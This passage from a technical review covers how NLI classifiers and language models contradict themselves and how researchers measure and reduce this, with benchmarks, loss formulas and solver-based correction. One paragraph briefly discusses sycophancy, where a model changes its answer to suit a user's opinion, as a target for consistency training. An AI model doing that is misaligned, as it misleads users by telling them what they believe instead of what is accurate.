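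For the strongest models, the floor is too pessimistic because some of the labels are doubtful. "Savir will probably be at the party" doesn't follow from "Savir might be at the party", so the benchmark counts "yes" as the correct answer to whether it is *false* that he will probably be there. But a statement that doesn't follow from another can still be true. Questions about whether a conclusion is valid or invalid avoid this problem, and the largest Gemma 4 model had an accuracy of 1.00 on them, rounded to two decimals.

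Leaving out all negated questions raises that model's floor to 0.977 and Opus 4.7's from 0.570 to 0.870. Even then, only ten of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5. Most of the small models do favour one answer regardless of the question.

### Swapped sentences and orderings

The symmetry rule, that two sentences contradict each other in either order, needs no negated questions. De Paiva and colleagues tested it on 93 pairs of sentences about mathematics that people had written as contradictions. Across five LLMs, 49 of 495 contradictions failed the test. (Five times 93 is 465, but the rate is about one in ten either way.)

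Some of these failures may come from the program that extracted labels from the replies. It searched the first sentence of each reply for keywords and recorded "neutral" if it found no clear label. A contradiction in one order and an unreadable reply in the other would then look like an asymmetry. The models are also old by now, as the newest date from 2024.

De Paiva and colleagues found a larger inconsistency when they asked GPT-4 to write sentences that were neutral towards a given one and then to label the pairs. It labelled 41.4% of its neutral pairs as entailment. Tests of whether a sentence entails itself produced only three errors in 2,312. In one of them, the model chose "neutral", explaining that the two sentences were identical, so there was no inference between them.

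Rules about order apply to more than three sentences at a time. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave 12 models sets of 20 books and films or 20 people and asked about every pair, in both orders, which came first. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, all the items fit on one line with every arrow pointing forward. If A comes before B, B before C and C before A, at least one arrow must point backward. For $N$ items, the inconsistency score is

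$$\frac{\text{number of backward arrows}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

A model that always answered "before" would have an inconsistency score of 100%, since it would contradict itself whenever a pair was reversed. Finding the line with the fewest backward arrows is too hard to do exactly, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation, which can overstate the inconsistency. A second method, which moves the items along the line until they fit the answers as well as possible, gave very similar scores.

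The next table shows results for five of the models, in percent. The last column comes from a different test. Lin and colleagues described an invented map by stating how far each place lies from the next, then asked about the relative east–west position of every pair. The description determines all the correct answers, so this column shows an ordinary error rate.

| Model | Books and films | Ancient figures | Recent figures | Errors on the invented map |
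|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 26.7 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 76.2 |

The first four models gave far fewer contradictory answers about recent celebrities such as Michael Jackson than about obscure medieval poets. This suggests that many contradictions come from missing knowledge. When a model lacks the dates for a pair, its answer is a guess, and separate guesses about many pairs are unlikely to fit a single chronological order.

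The reasoning models o4-mini and o1-mini were less consistent than GPT-4o about books and films, possibly because reasoning doesn't supply missing dates. On the invented map, where the prompt contained every fact and the models had to add up distances, they made few or no errors, while GPT-4o got most answers wrong. Together with the CRTBench results, this makes it likely that reasoning improves consistency mainly when the answer follows from the prompt.

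Lin and colleagues' results for some of the other models are hard to explain. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters had an inconsistency score of 74.8% on the east–west order of American cities, compared with zero for GPT-4o, but its error rate on a difficult family tree was only 8.8%. A model that can work out distant family relationships can presumably tell whether Seattle is west of New York, so the format of the questions may have caused part of the inconsistency.

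### Rules for probabilities

A one-word answer doesn't show how confident a model is. Two models may both answer "yes" to a statement and "no" to its negation, even when one is confident and the other is nearly guessing. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers allow finer tests of consistency.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, test the logical consistency of 12 pretrained models that were not further trained as chatbots. Their test suite, ProbCT, gives a model an unfinished sentence, such as "A Golden Retriever is a", and measures the probability the model assigns to a particular next word. Many different words may be good continuations, so the researchers rescale this probability to estimate how plausible the word is under the model. A model passes a test if its probabilities satisfy a logical rule better than coin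 flips would.

The models passed only 16% to 23% of the negation tests, in which they should judge exactly one of two sentences plausible, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog". Model size made little difference to these results. In the implication tests, a model that judges it plausible that a Golden Retriever is a dog should also judge it plausible that it is a mammal. Larger models did worse on these tests. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters passed 79.7% of them, and the version with 12 billion passed 45.2%.

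Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the scoring gives a good reason for this. If $p$ is the plausibility of "dog" and $q$ that of "mammal", the model satisfies the rule with probability

$$1 - p(1-q),$$

and has to beat the 75% that coin flips would reach. A model that finds both words implausible, with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, gets 82% and passes. A model with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ gets 64% and fails, although it finds both true statements plausible. A larger model can therefore lose points by learning that people usually call a Golden Retriever a dog and only rarely a mammal. The results describe what the models expect to read, and a chatbot that answers direct questions might do much better.

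*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) is more relevant to classifiers. It tests 21 open models of the same general kind as the commercial decision model Jev. These models return a probability for each permitted answer. The benchmark checks 50 laws of probability and choice on each of 240 invented cases from areas such as customer support, for a total of 12,000 tests. A model passes a test if its probabilities come within 0.05 of satisfying the law.

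The simplest law is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If a model gives 0.80 to "the customer asks for a refund" and 0.25 to "the customer does not ask for a refund", the sum is 1.05, which is just within the allowed error. Another law is that the probability of two statements both being true can't exceed the probability of either one. If the statements have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, a model that gives 0.66 to both together fails. Other laws require that the probability of a merged option equals the sum of the probabilities of the two original options, or that an answer doesn't depend on which other questions are in the same request.

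Overall, the models passed between 56.5% and 83.9% of the tests. Nearly all kept their answers independent of the other questions in the request, but no model passed more than 32.5% of the tests on negation. The models passed only 7% of the negation tests that asked whether it is false that the answer to another question is yes. That wording is clumsy but, unlike "Is it not correct that", unambiguous.

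A program that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability passed 89.4% of the consistency checks, more than any of the real models. It gives 0.5 to each statement and 0.5 to its negation, which always adds up to 1. It can still fail when the number of options changes. If two of three options are merged, the merged option should get two thirds, but the program gives it a half. The program's accuracy was 39.8%, which is chance level, while the 14 models built on text-generating networks had accuracies of 82% to 89%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the same point about economic tests of coherence, noting that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

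Consistency checks are most useful where nobody knows the correct answers yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr designed theirs for such cases and applied them to chess engines, forecasts and legal decisions. If a model gives a 30% chance that something will happen by 2030 and a 20% chance that it will happen by 2035, we know without waiting until 2030 that at least one of the forecasts is wrong. According to Feng, later work found that LLM forecasters' consistency scores correlated with the accuracy of their forecasts.

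## Methods that make predictions consistent

Logical rules can also help remove contradictions. A developer can train a classifier to follow the rules or use them to correct its answers afterwards. Both approaches make answers much more consistent, but not always more accurate.

### From a rule to a training loss

A classifier either follows a rule or breaks it, but training requires a measure that changes gradually, so Li and colleagues replace true and false with the classifier's probabilities. If A and B have the probabilities $a$ and $b$, "A and B" becomes the product $ab$, and "if A, then B" becomes $\min(1, b/a)$, which is 1 when B is at least as probable as A and falls towards 0 as B becomes less probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of this value.

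Let $c(P,H)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to "contradiction" for the premise P and the hypothesis H. The symmetry rule works in both directions, so its loss is

$$L_{\text{sym}} = |\ln c(P,H) - \ln c(H,P)|.$$

If the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

For a chain of entailments, with $e$ for the probability of entailment, the loss is

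$$\max\big(0,\; \ln e(P,H) + \ln e(H,Z) - \ln e(P,Z)\big).$$

Suppose the first two entailments have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.4. The condition then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the loss is $\ln(0.72/0.4) \approx 0.59$. The loss would be zero if the conclusion had a probability of 0.72 or more.

The same conversion gives a true label the loss $-\ln y$, where $y$ is the probability of the correct label. This is the cross-entropy loss that nearly all classifiers already use. Li and colleagues add the three losses together:

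$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{sym}} L_{\text{sym}} + \lambda_{\text{tran}} L_{\text{tran}}.$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the influence of each rule.

The rule losses don't use true labels, so they work on any text. Li and colleagues applied them to their labelled pairs in swapped order, and to 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of unlabelled photo captions. The symmetry loss can correct a classifier even when it predicts the same label in both orders. For example, if it gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the loss is 0.41. In the first round of training, about 98% of the caption pairs had a loss above zero, compared with 7% of the triples.

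### Fewer violations, equal accuracy

The next table shows the effect on BERT when it was fine-tuned on all the labelled NLI data. The baseline got the same two rounds of fine-tuning as the others, but using only the labels. All figures are percentages, and the four middle columns are violation rates.

| Training | Symmetry, all cases | Symmetry, condition holds | Transitivity, all cases | Transitivity, condition holds | Accuracy, SNLI / MNLI |
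|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 / 84.0 |
| Plus swapped training pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 90.3 / 84.1 |
| Plus caption pairs | 1.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 90.5 / 84.3 |
| Plus caption triples | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 90.2 / 84.2 |

Violations fell sharply and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy stayed stable partly because Li and colleagues chose the weights $\lambda$ by accuracy on development data. Larger weights made accuracy significantly worse.

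Li and colleagues write that their losses can almost annihilate the inconsistencies. This claim fits the violation rates over all cases much better than the rates over cases where the rule's condition holds. BERT still broke the symmetry rule for a quarter of the pairs in which it predicted a contradiction, but it predicted far fewer contradictions. In the run with published counts, the number of caption pairs with a predicted contradiction in at least one order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. This accounts for a fivefold drop in violations, and better agreement between the two orders accounts for a further factor of about 2.5.

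The transitivity results have the same weakness. When BERT predicted that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, it failed to predict that P contradicts Z in 49.6% of cases before the training and 46.5% after. For chains of two entailments, the failure rate fell only from 16.0% to 15.1%. The improvement came mainly from the two rules that start with a neutral pair and from BERT answering "neutral" more often.

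Many of these new answers may be correct, since random captions are mostly neutral to each other. But Li and colleagues note that the rule losses alone can push every prediction towards "neutral", which satisfies the rules but is uninformative. Training needs some labelled data to prevent this.

With rule losses, a small share of the labels is enough to improve consistency, but not to match the baseline's accuracy. BERT trained on 1% of the labels with all the rule losses broke the symmetry rule in 34.0% of the cases where the rule's condition held, far less often than the baseline trained on all the labels. Its accuracy on SNLI was 80.6%, ten points lower than the baseline's.

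### Searching for sentences that break a rule

Random captions rarely form chains that test a transitivity rule. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, had already searched for more useful sentences. Their method resembles adversarial training against misspellings, but it searches for sentences where the model's predictions break a rule, rather than sentences the model misclassifies, so it doesn't need labels for them.

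They measure a violation by how far the probability of the condition exceeds that of the conclusion:

$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{condition}) - p(\text{conclusion})\big).$$

A condition with two parts gets the lower of their two probabilities. The two examples above would therefore have losses of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The search starts with ordinary sentences and changes a word, removes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence. It keeps changes that increase the violation, while a language model rules out implausible sentences. In one example, the first sentence describes a boy drinking from a fountain. A network called DAM judged that this entails "A male is getting a drink of water". The search then copied that second sentence and changed "male" to "man". DAM judged that the "male" sentence entails the "man" sentence, which is wrong because the male may be a boy. However,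 it didn't judge that the first sentence entails the "man" sentence. The change raised the violation from 0.00 to 0.94.

Adversarial regularisation repeats the search for every batch of training examples and trains the classifier on both the labels and the worst violations found. It reduced violations in three pre-BERT networks but raised their accuracy on SNLI by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On MNLI, two of the networks gained less than a point and the weakest gained 2.7.

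The gains were much larger on sentence pairs that Minervini and Riedel had picked from SNLI for their high violations. They tested each pair in both orders, using SNLI's label for the original order and adding one by hand for the swapped order. On 100 pairs picked with DAM, the training raised DAM's accuracy from 47.4% to 83.3%. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the pairs were DAM's worst cases and almost any change to the network would have helped. Another network, ESIM, got 72.4% on them without any special training. Pairs picked with other networks are a fairer test, and on two such sets DAM improved from 55.7% to 71.4% and from 81.5% to 93.0%.

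### Rules with exceptions

Training a model to treat a rule as strict teaches it something false if the rule has exceptions. For example, the rule that birds fly is wrong for penguins. *RULEBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that rules with exceptions are common. Of 7,015 rules defined on DBpedia, a large database of facts, only 11% have a confidence above 95%.

They give a model facts and rules in plain English and train it to estimate how probable a conclusion is. If two people who have a child together are married with a probability of 0.7, and Laure and Mike have a child together, the target for "Laure and Mike are married" is 0.7. For a target $w$ and a predicted probability $p$, the loss is

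$$-w \ln p - (1-w)\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is smallest when $p = w$. With $w = 0.7$, a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and a nearly certain 0.99 gives 1.39, so the model learns not to be overconfident.

The training set for single rules has 3.2 million examples from 161 rules. A formal reasoning program calculates the targets, including for cases where rules conflict. Saeed and colleagues report that the model can apply rules it hasn't seen in training and that what it learns about negation and symmetry carries over to other datasets. But the model learns to draw conclusions from rules in its input, which doesn't guarantee that its answers to separate questions will agree.

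### Letting a solver choose the answers

Training isn't always possible, especially when a company only lets people query its model. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) instead stores a model's answers in a memory and corrects them there. Each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and each rule has its own weight. A weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of changed answers and broken rules.

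Kassner and colleagues took their rules from existing databases and filtered many of them by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which avoids this work by using an NLI model to compare the answers and supply the rules. In the paper's example, a model's top answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. The NLI model detects a contradiction, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

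For yes/no questions, ConCoRD's cost has the form

$$\sum_{\text{changed answers}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; \sum_{\text{broken rules}} -\ln(1-q),$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $q$ is the NLI model's confidence in the rule. (A further setting, left out here, controls how much the solver trusts each model.)

Kassner and colleagues' model classified as true the statements that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. The rules are that a tree is a plant and that no plant is a vertebrate. Each rule has an invented confidence of 0.99, so the penalty for breaking it is 4.6. If the model's confidence is 0.95 for "tree", 0.9 for "plant" and 0.8 for "vertebrate", the penalties for changing these answers are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4. The last column of the table instead uses confidences of 0.7 for "tree", 0.7 for "plant" and 0.95 for "vertebrate".

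| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Broken rule | Cost | Cost with a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no plant is a vertebrate | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| yes | yes | no | none | **1.4** | 2.9 |
| yes | no | yes | a tree is a plant | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| no | yes | no | none | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| no | no | yes | none | 5.1 | **1.7** |

The three remaining combinations score worse than the best one in either case. With the original confidences, the solver correctly drops "vertebrate". Dropping "plant" would be worse because it would also contradict "tree". With the other confidences, the solver labels a pine as a vertebrate and neither a tree nor a plant. This removes the contradiction but makes all three answers wrong, when two were correct before.

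The main limit of all these methods is that the rules exclude some combinations of answers but still allow many false ones. The solver can only choose among the allowed combinations by confidence, so a wrong answer with high confidence can overturn a correct one.

### Why accuracy rose

In practice, the solver corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Both studies asked Macaw question-answering models about 85 animals and plants. The table uses F1 to measure accuracy because most of the correct answers were "no", so a model that always said "no" would be right most of the time. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers follow. The figures are percentages for the smaller of the two Macaw models in ConCoRD and for a Macaw model of the same size in BeliefBank.

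| Method | F1 before | F1 after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank's solver | 69.3 | 85.8 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| ConCoRD, rules from an NLI model | 83.1 | 91.4 | 83.5 | 92.0 |
| ConCoRD, BeliefBank's rules | 83.1 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 93.4 |

The two studies start from different scores, so BeliefBank's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better method. ConCoRD's two rows can be compared with each other. Its answers were more consistent but less accurate with BeliefBank's rules than with the NLI model's rules, so greater consistency can come with lower accuracy.

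BeliefBank improved accuracy, but the reported gain is probably overstated. Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels with the same rules that the solver enforces, which made those labels easier for the solver to match. The model's errors were also relatively easy to correct. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A false statement like this often contradicts several true ones that the model also accepts, so the solver can easily reject it.

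Outvoting can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. The model correctly predicted that a rat is not a cat, but it also predicted that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked such features to cats, and because of their combined weight, the solver changed the first prediction to say that a rat is a cat.

Kassner and colleagues also put earlier answers into the prompt for later questions. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt included a reminder that a swallow isn't a fish. These reminders raised F1 to 79.5% without the solver and 86.6% with it. They also spread mistakes, as when an earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal led the model to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

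ConCoRD's solver is fast, but finding the rules takes many calls to the NLI model. Each animal or plant has about 150 questions, and so about 22,000 ordered pairs of answers to compare. A developer with thousands of unrelated texts would need to select the pairs worth checking.

### Instruction tuning

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable responses. Because the training data often contains the same request in many wordings, instruction tuning might also make a model more consistent. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with ten versions of it, each tuned on different instructions. They then fine-tuned the models on classification tasks from BECEL, the benchmark of Jang and colleagues, and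 measured the percentage of answers that were consistent, averaged over the tasks.

| Measure | Original | Tuned, lowest | Tuned, average | Tuned, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.4 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Consistency under paraphrase | 84.7 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Consistency under negation | 42.3 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 51.9 |

All ten versions did better than the original on every measure, but often by very little. Even the best one handled only about half of the negations consistently. On a separate test with paraphrased questions about facts, the results were mixed. The original was consistent in 81.9% of cases and the tuned versions in 80.5% to 84.8%. Instruction tuning evidently helps, but it doesn't replace training aimed at consistency. (The model is also from 2023, and today's assistants get much more training after the initial stage.)

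### Training language models to agree with themselves

Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. *CC-LEARN* (2025) gives the reward for a whole group of similar questions rather than for each question. The reward includes accuracy across the group, so the model can't get it just by repeating the same wrong answer.

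Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, trained a judge model without using correct answers. A judge model is a language model that decides whether an AI system's response breaks a set of rules. It acts as a classifier with three labels: yes, no and unsure. A response that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so a judge should reach the same verdict whether it sees all the rules at once or checks them one at a time.

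The study tested six judges with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. For 40% to 80% of 500 conversations, a judge's verdict changed depending on whether it saw the rules separately or all together. The judges were nearly always more lenient with the full set. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that a response about giving melatonin to a child broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57. Requiring the judges to go through every rule in writing helped three of the six and made two worse.

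Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, by rewarding it when its overall verdict matched its original rule-by-rule judgments. On new conversations, the rate of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the model's overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its judgments on single rules. The model also still used all three labels, so the improvement did not come from a trivial solution such as always giving the same verdict.

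Whether the new verdicts are better is another matter, because the rules have no official correct answers for these conversations. The rule-by-rule judgments may be too strict. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in

$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\%$$

of harmless conversations. Training the overall verdict to match would then copy the false alarms. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction, with the single judgments adapting to the overall verdict, would be equally valid. Consistency alone can't decide between the two.

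In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want developers to train language models for consistency much more widely, using an objective that combines an ordinary training loss with a score for how consistent related answers are. Like Li and colleagues, they keep the ordinary loss to prevent trivial solutions. One of their main targets is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. They propose rewarding the model for giving the same answer whatever the user believes, but they also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

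## Edits that should change the answer

The review "I would not watch this again" is negative. Replacing one letter, an edit distance of 1, produces "I would now watch this again", which is positive. A classifier that keeps its label after this edit is wrong. Other one-character edits also reverse the meaning, such as "no good" to "so good", "hired" to "fired" and "typical" to "atypical".

### Distance and meaning

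Edit distance is only a rough guide to meaning. "I would not wacth this again" is at distance 2 from the original review and "I would not see this again" is at distance 5, but both are negative. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls a distance aligned with the true labels if inputs with the same label are always closer to each other than to inputs with a different label. Edit distance isn't aligned in this sense.

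Let $k^*(S)$ be the smallest number of character edits that turns the text $S$ into one with a different true label. Suppose a classifier is right on $S$ and gives the same label to every string within distance $k$. If $k \geq k^*(S)$, it must be wrong on at least one of those strings. For the review above, $k^*$ is 1, so even a certificate that covers a single edit guarantees an error. Robust accuracy has the same flaw when it counts the original label as correct for every allowed edit, because a classifier that labels every string correctly would then score below 100%.

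A distance aligned with the true labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance and one example of each label, a program could classify any input perfectly by giving it the nearest example's label. Comparing sentence vectors is a common substitute, but *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the usual sentence encoders have trouble recognising antonyms.

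Tramèr and colleagues showed the consequences with images of handwritten digits. One classifier had a verified accuracy of 87% for pixel changes within a stated limit. When the researchers edited digits by hand within this limit, people gave 88% of them a new label. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images, about the rate expected if it had never changed its answer.

Most single-character edits don't change a text's meaning, and Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that replacing whole words is much more likely to do so. But HotFlip and LEAF both exclude edits that produce another real word, so they can't show whether a classifier responds to a change such as "not" to "now".

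Some edits produce a real word without changing the meaning. Tran's (2026) *perturber*, a tool for testing language models with 68 kinds of edit, includes swaps such as "its" for "it's". On a set of multiple-choice science questions, such swaps barely changed any model's accuracy, but they changed around fifty answers per model. Counting misspelled or replaced words can't distinguish these swaps from one between "not" and "now", because only the context determines whether the meaning has changed.

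### Two opposite failures

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give names to the two ways a classifier can react wrongly to an edit. It is *fickle* if it changes its label although the true label stays the same, and *obstinate* if it keeps its label although the true label changes. With $f$ for the classifier, $O$ for the true label and $S'$ for the edited text, the definitions are

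$$\text{fickle: } f(S') \neq f(S),\; O(S') = O(S); \qquad \text{obstinate: } f(S') = f(S),\; O(S') \neq O(S).$$

In both cases the classifier must be right on the original text. A classifier that gives every text the same label is never fickle but always obstinate. One that changes its label after every edit has the reverse problem, so a useful test has to measure both failures.

Recent language models still change their answers when irrelevant text is added to a question. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found substantial changes in GPT-5.5's individual answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out, so its accuracy on whole benchmarks changed by no more than 0.9%.

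Chen and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa for both failures on sentence pairs. Their search tests for fickleness by replacing words with near-synonyms, starting with those that most affect the classifier's output and replacing as many as necessary. It tests for obstinacy by replacing a single word with an antonym from WordNet, a dictionary database.

One example comes from QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed the prediction to "not duplicate". Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the prediction at "duplicate" and raised the confidence to 97.6%.

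Swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the true label, so Chen and colleagues limited the obstinacy test to pairs where it probably would. In QQP, they used only duplicates, because an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into duplicates. In the NLI dataset MNLI, they left out neutral pairs. Another test added or removed negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it".

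### Training against fickleness

Chen and colleagues trained the classifiers to ignore synonyms and measured the effect on obstinacy. Their main method was SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. They also tried A2T, a form of adversarial training with synonyms. The next table shows BERT's attack success rates, in percent, for synonyms (fickleness) and antonyms (obstinacy). The last two rows are versions of their own method, balanced adversarial training.

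| Training | Accuracy, MNLI | Synonyms, MNLI | Antonyms, MNLI | Synonyms, QQP | Antonyms, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| Balanced, pairs | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 | 16.0 | 22.5 |
| Balanced, triplets | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER made BERT far less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and synonyms would have seen a clear improvement. RoBERTa's antonym rate on MNLI rose even more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. SAFER raised the antonym rate by 2 to 11 points in all six combinations of model and dataset for which Chen and colleagues give figures.

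The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. A2T reduced both failures in BERT, and in RoBERTa it raised the antonym rate by only one to two points. A2T also protected less well against synonyms than SAFER did, so the trade-off may appear only when training makes a model resistant enough to synonym changes. Using smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each update) in SAFER training lowered the synonym rate further and raised the antonym rate, which fits this explanation.

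In the negation test, SAFER made the models more likely to keep their answer on QQP when negation should have changed it, but Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off on MNLI. One possible reason is that "not" is a strong cue for contradiction in NLI data, so a classifier may keep responding to it even after learning to ignore synonym swaps.

### Pairs and triplets

Balanced adversarial training teaches the classifier about both kinds of edit at once. For each training text $S$, a program creates a version $S_f$ with synonyms and a version $S_o$ with an antonym. The training then moves the classifier's internal vector for $S_f$ towards the one for $S$, and moves the vector for $S_o$ away from it. With $d$ for the distance between two vectors, the pair version adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

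$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\, d(S, S_f) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(S, S_o)\big).$$

The first added term penalises any distance between a text and its paraphrase. The second penalises an opposite that is closer than the margin $m$. The triplet version considers all three texts together:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(S, S_f) + m - d(S, S_o)\big).$$

The triplet term reaches zero only when the opposite is farther away than the paraphrase by at least the margin $m$. Suppose $m$ is 1, the paraphrase is at a distance of 0.3 and the opposite is at 0.4. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the term is 0.3 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.9. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the term falls to 0.3.

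Chen and colleagues used a margin of 1 and distances between 0 and 1. With these settings, neither maximum has an effect, and the triplet loss equals the pair loss with equal weights. The differences between the last two rows of the table must therefore come from the weights and chance, not from considering three texts together.

The method greatly reduced obstinacy. With triplets, BERT's antonym rate on MNLI fell from 57.5% to 34.3%. Its synonym rate also fell, from 36.6% to 25.7%, but SAFER had protected the model much better, lowering it to 10.6%. RoBERTa's synonym rate on MNLI was only about three points lower than with ordinary training.

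The antonym results probably overstate how well the classifiers learned to follow changes in meaning. Training and testing both used WordNet antonyms, and the test counts any change of label as a success. If an antonym turns an entailment into a contradiction, the wrong answer "neutral" also passes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an antonym shouldn't change the label at all. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "bad" replaces "great". A classifier that learns to react to every antonym could become fickle on such pairs, and the synonym test wouldn't detect this.

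### Would character edits show the same trade-off?

These experiments replaced whole words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of edit need separate tests. Training against misspellings might be less harmful, because most misspellings aren't real words and so have no meaning of their own.

Two earlier results suggest that a trade-off also exists for character-level edits. The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues make a classifier obstinate by design, because it can't distinguish two texts that differ only in words with the same code. The CLIP model trained with LEAF became less accurate on ordinary images when the training included edits that produced real words. But neither study measured how often a classifier kept its label after a one-character edit that should have changed it.

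A direct test would start with texts in which a one-character edit produces another real word and reverses the label. People would need to label the edited texts without seeing the originals, because some edits are ambiguous. In "I would now recommend this film", "now" could be a typing error for "not". The test would also need harmless misspellings of the same texts to measure fickleness.

The researchers would then train copies of one classifier against character edits with increasing strength. If obstinacy rose as fickleness fell, that would show the trade-off. Some copies should train only on edits that don't produce real words. If these also became more obstinate, the classifier would have learned to ignore small differences in general. If they didn't, the obstinacy in the other copies would come from training texts whose labels the edits had made wrong, and a dictionary check like LEAF's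 could prevent most of the harm.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual data

Earlier researchers had people write the edits instead of generating them automatically. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct label. The experts did not choose edits to fool a particular model. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A classifier's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it labels every example correctly.

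On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. It therefore got about 16% of the reviews right before the edit and wrong afterwards. Because there are only two labels, it gave the same answer both times in these cases, so it was obstinate on about one in six of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't noticeably harder. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove that a classifier is right about all similar texts.

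Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used such edits for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making only necessary changes. A simple classifier that weighs individual words scored 80.0% on the original reviews and 51.0%, close to guessing, on the edited ones. It had learned to treat words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words still suggested the old label.

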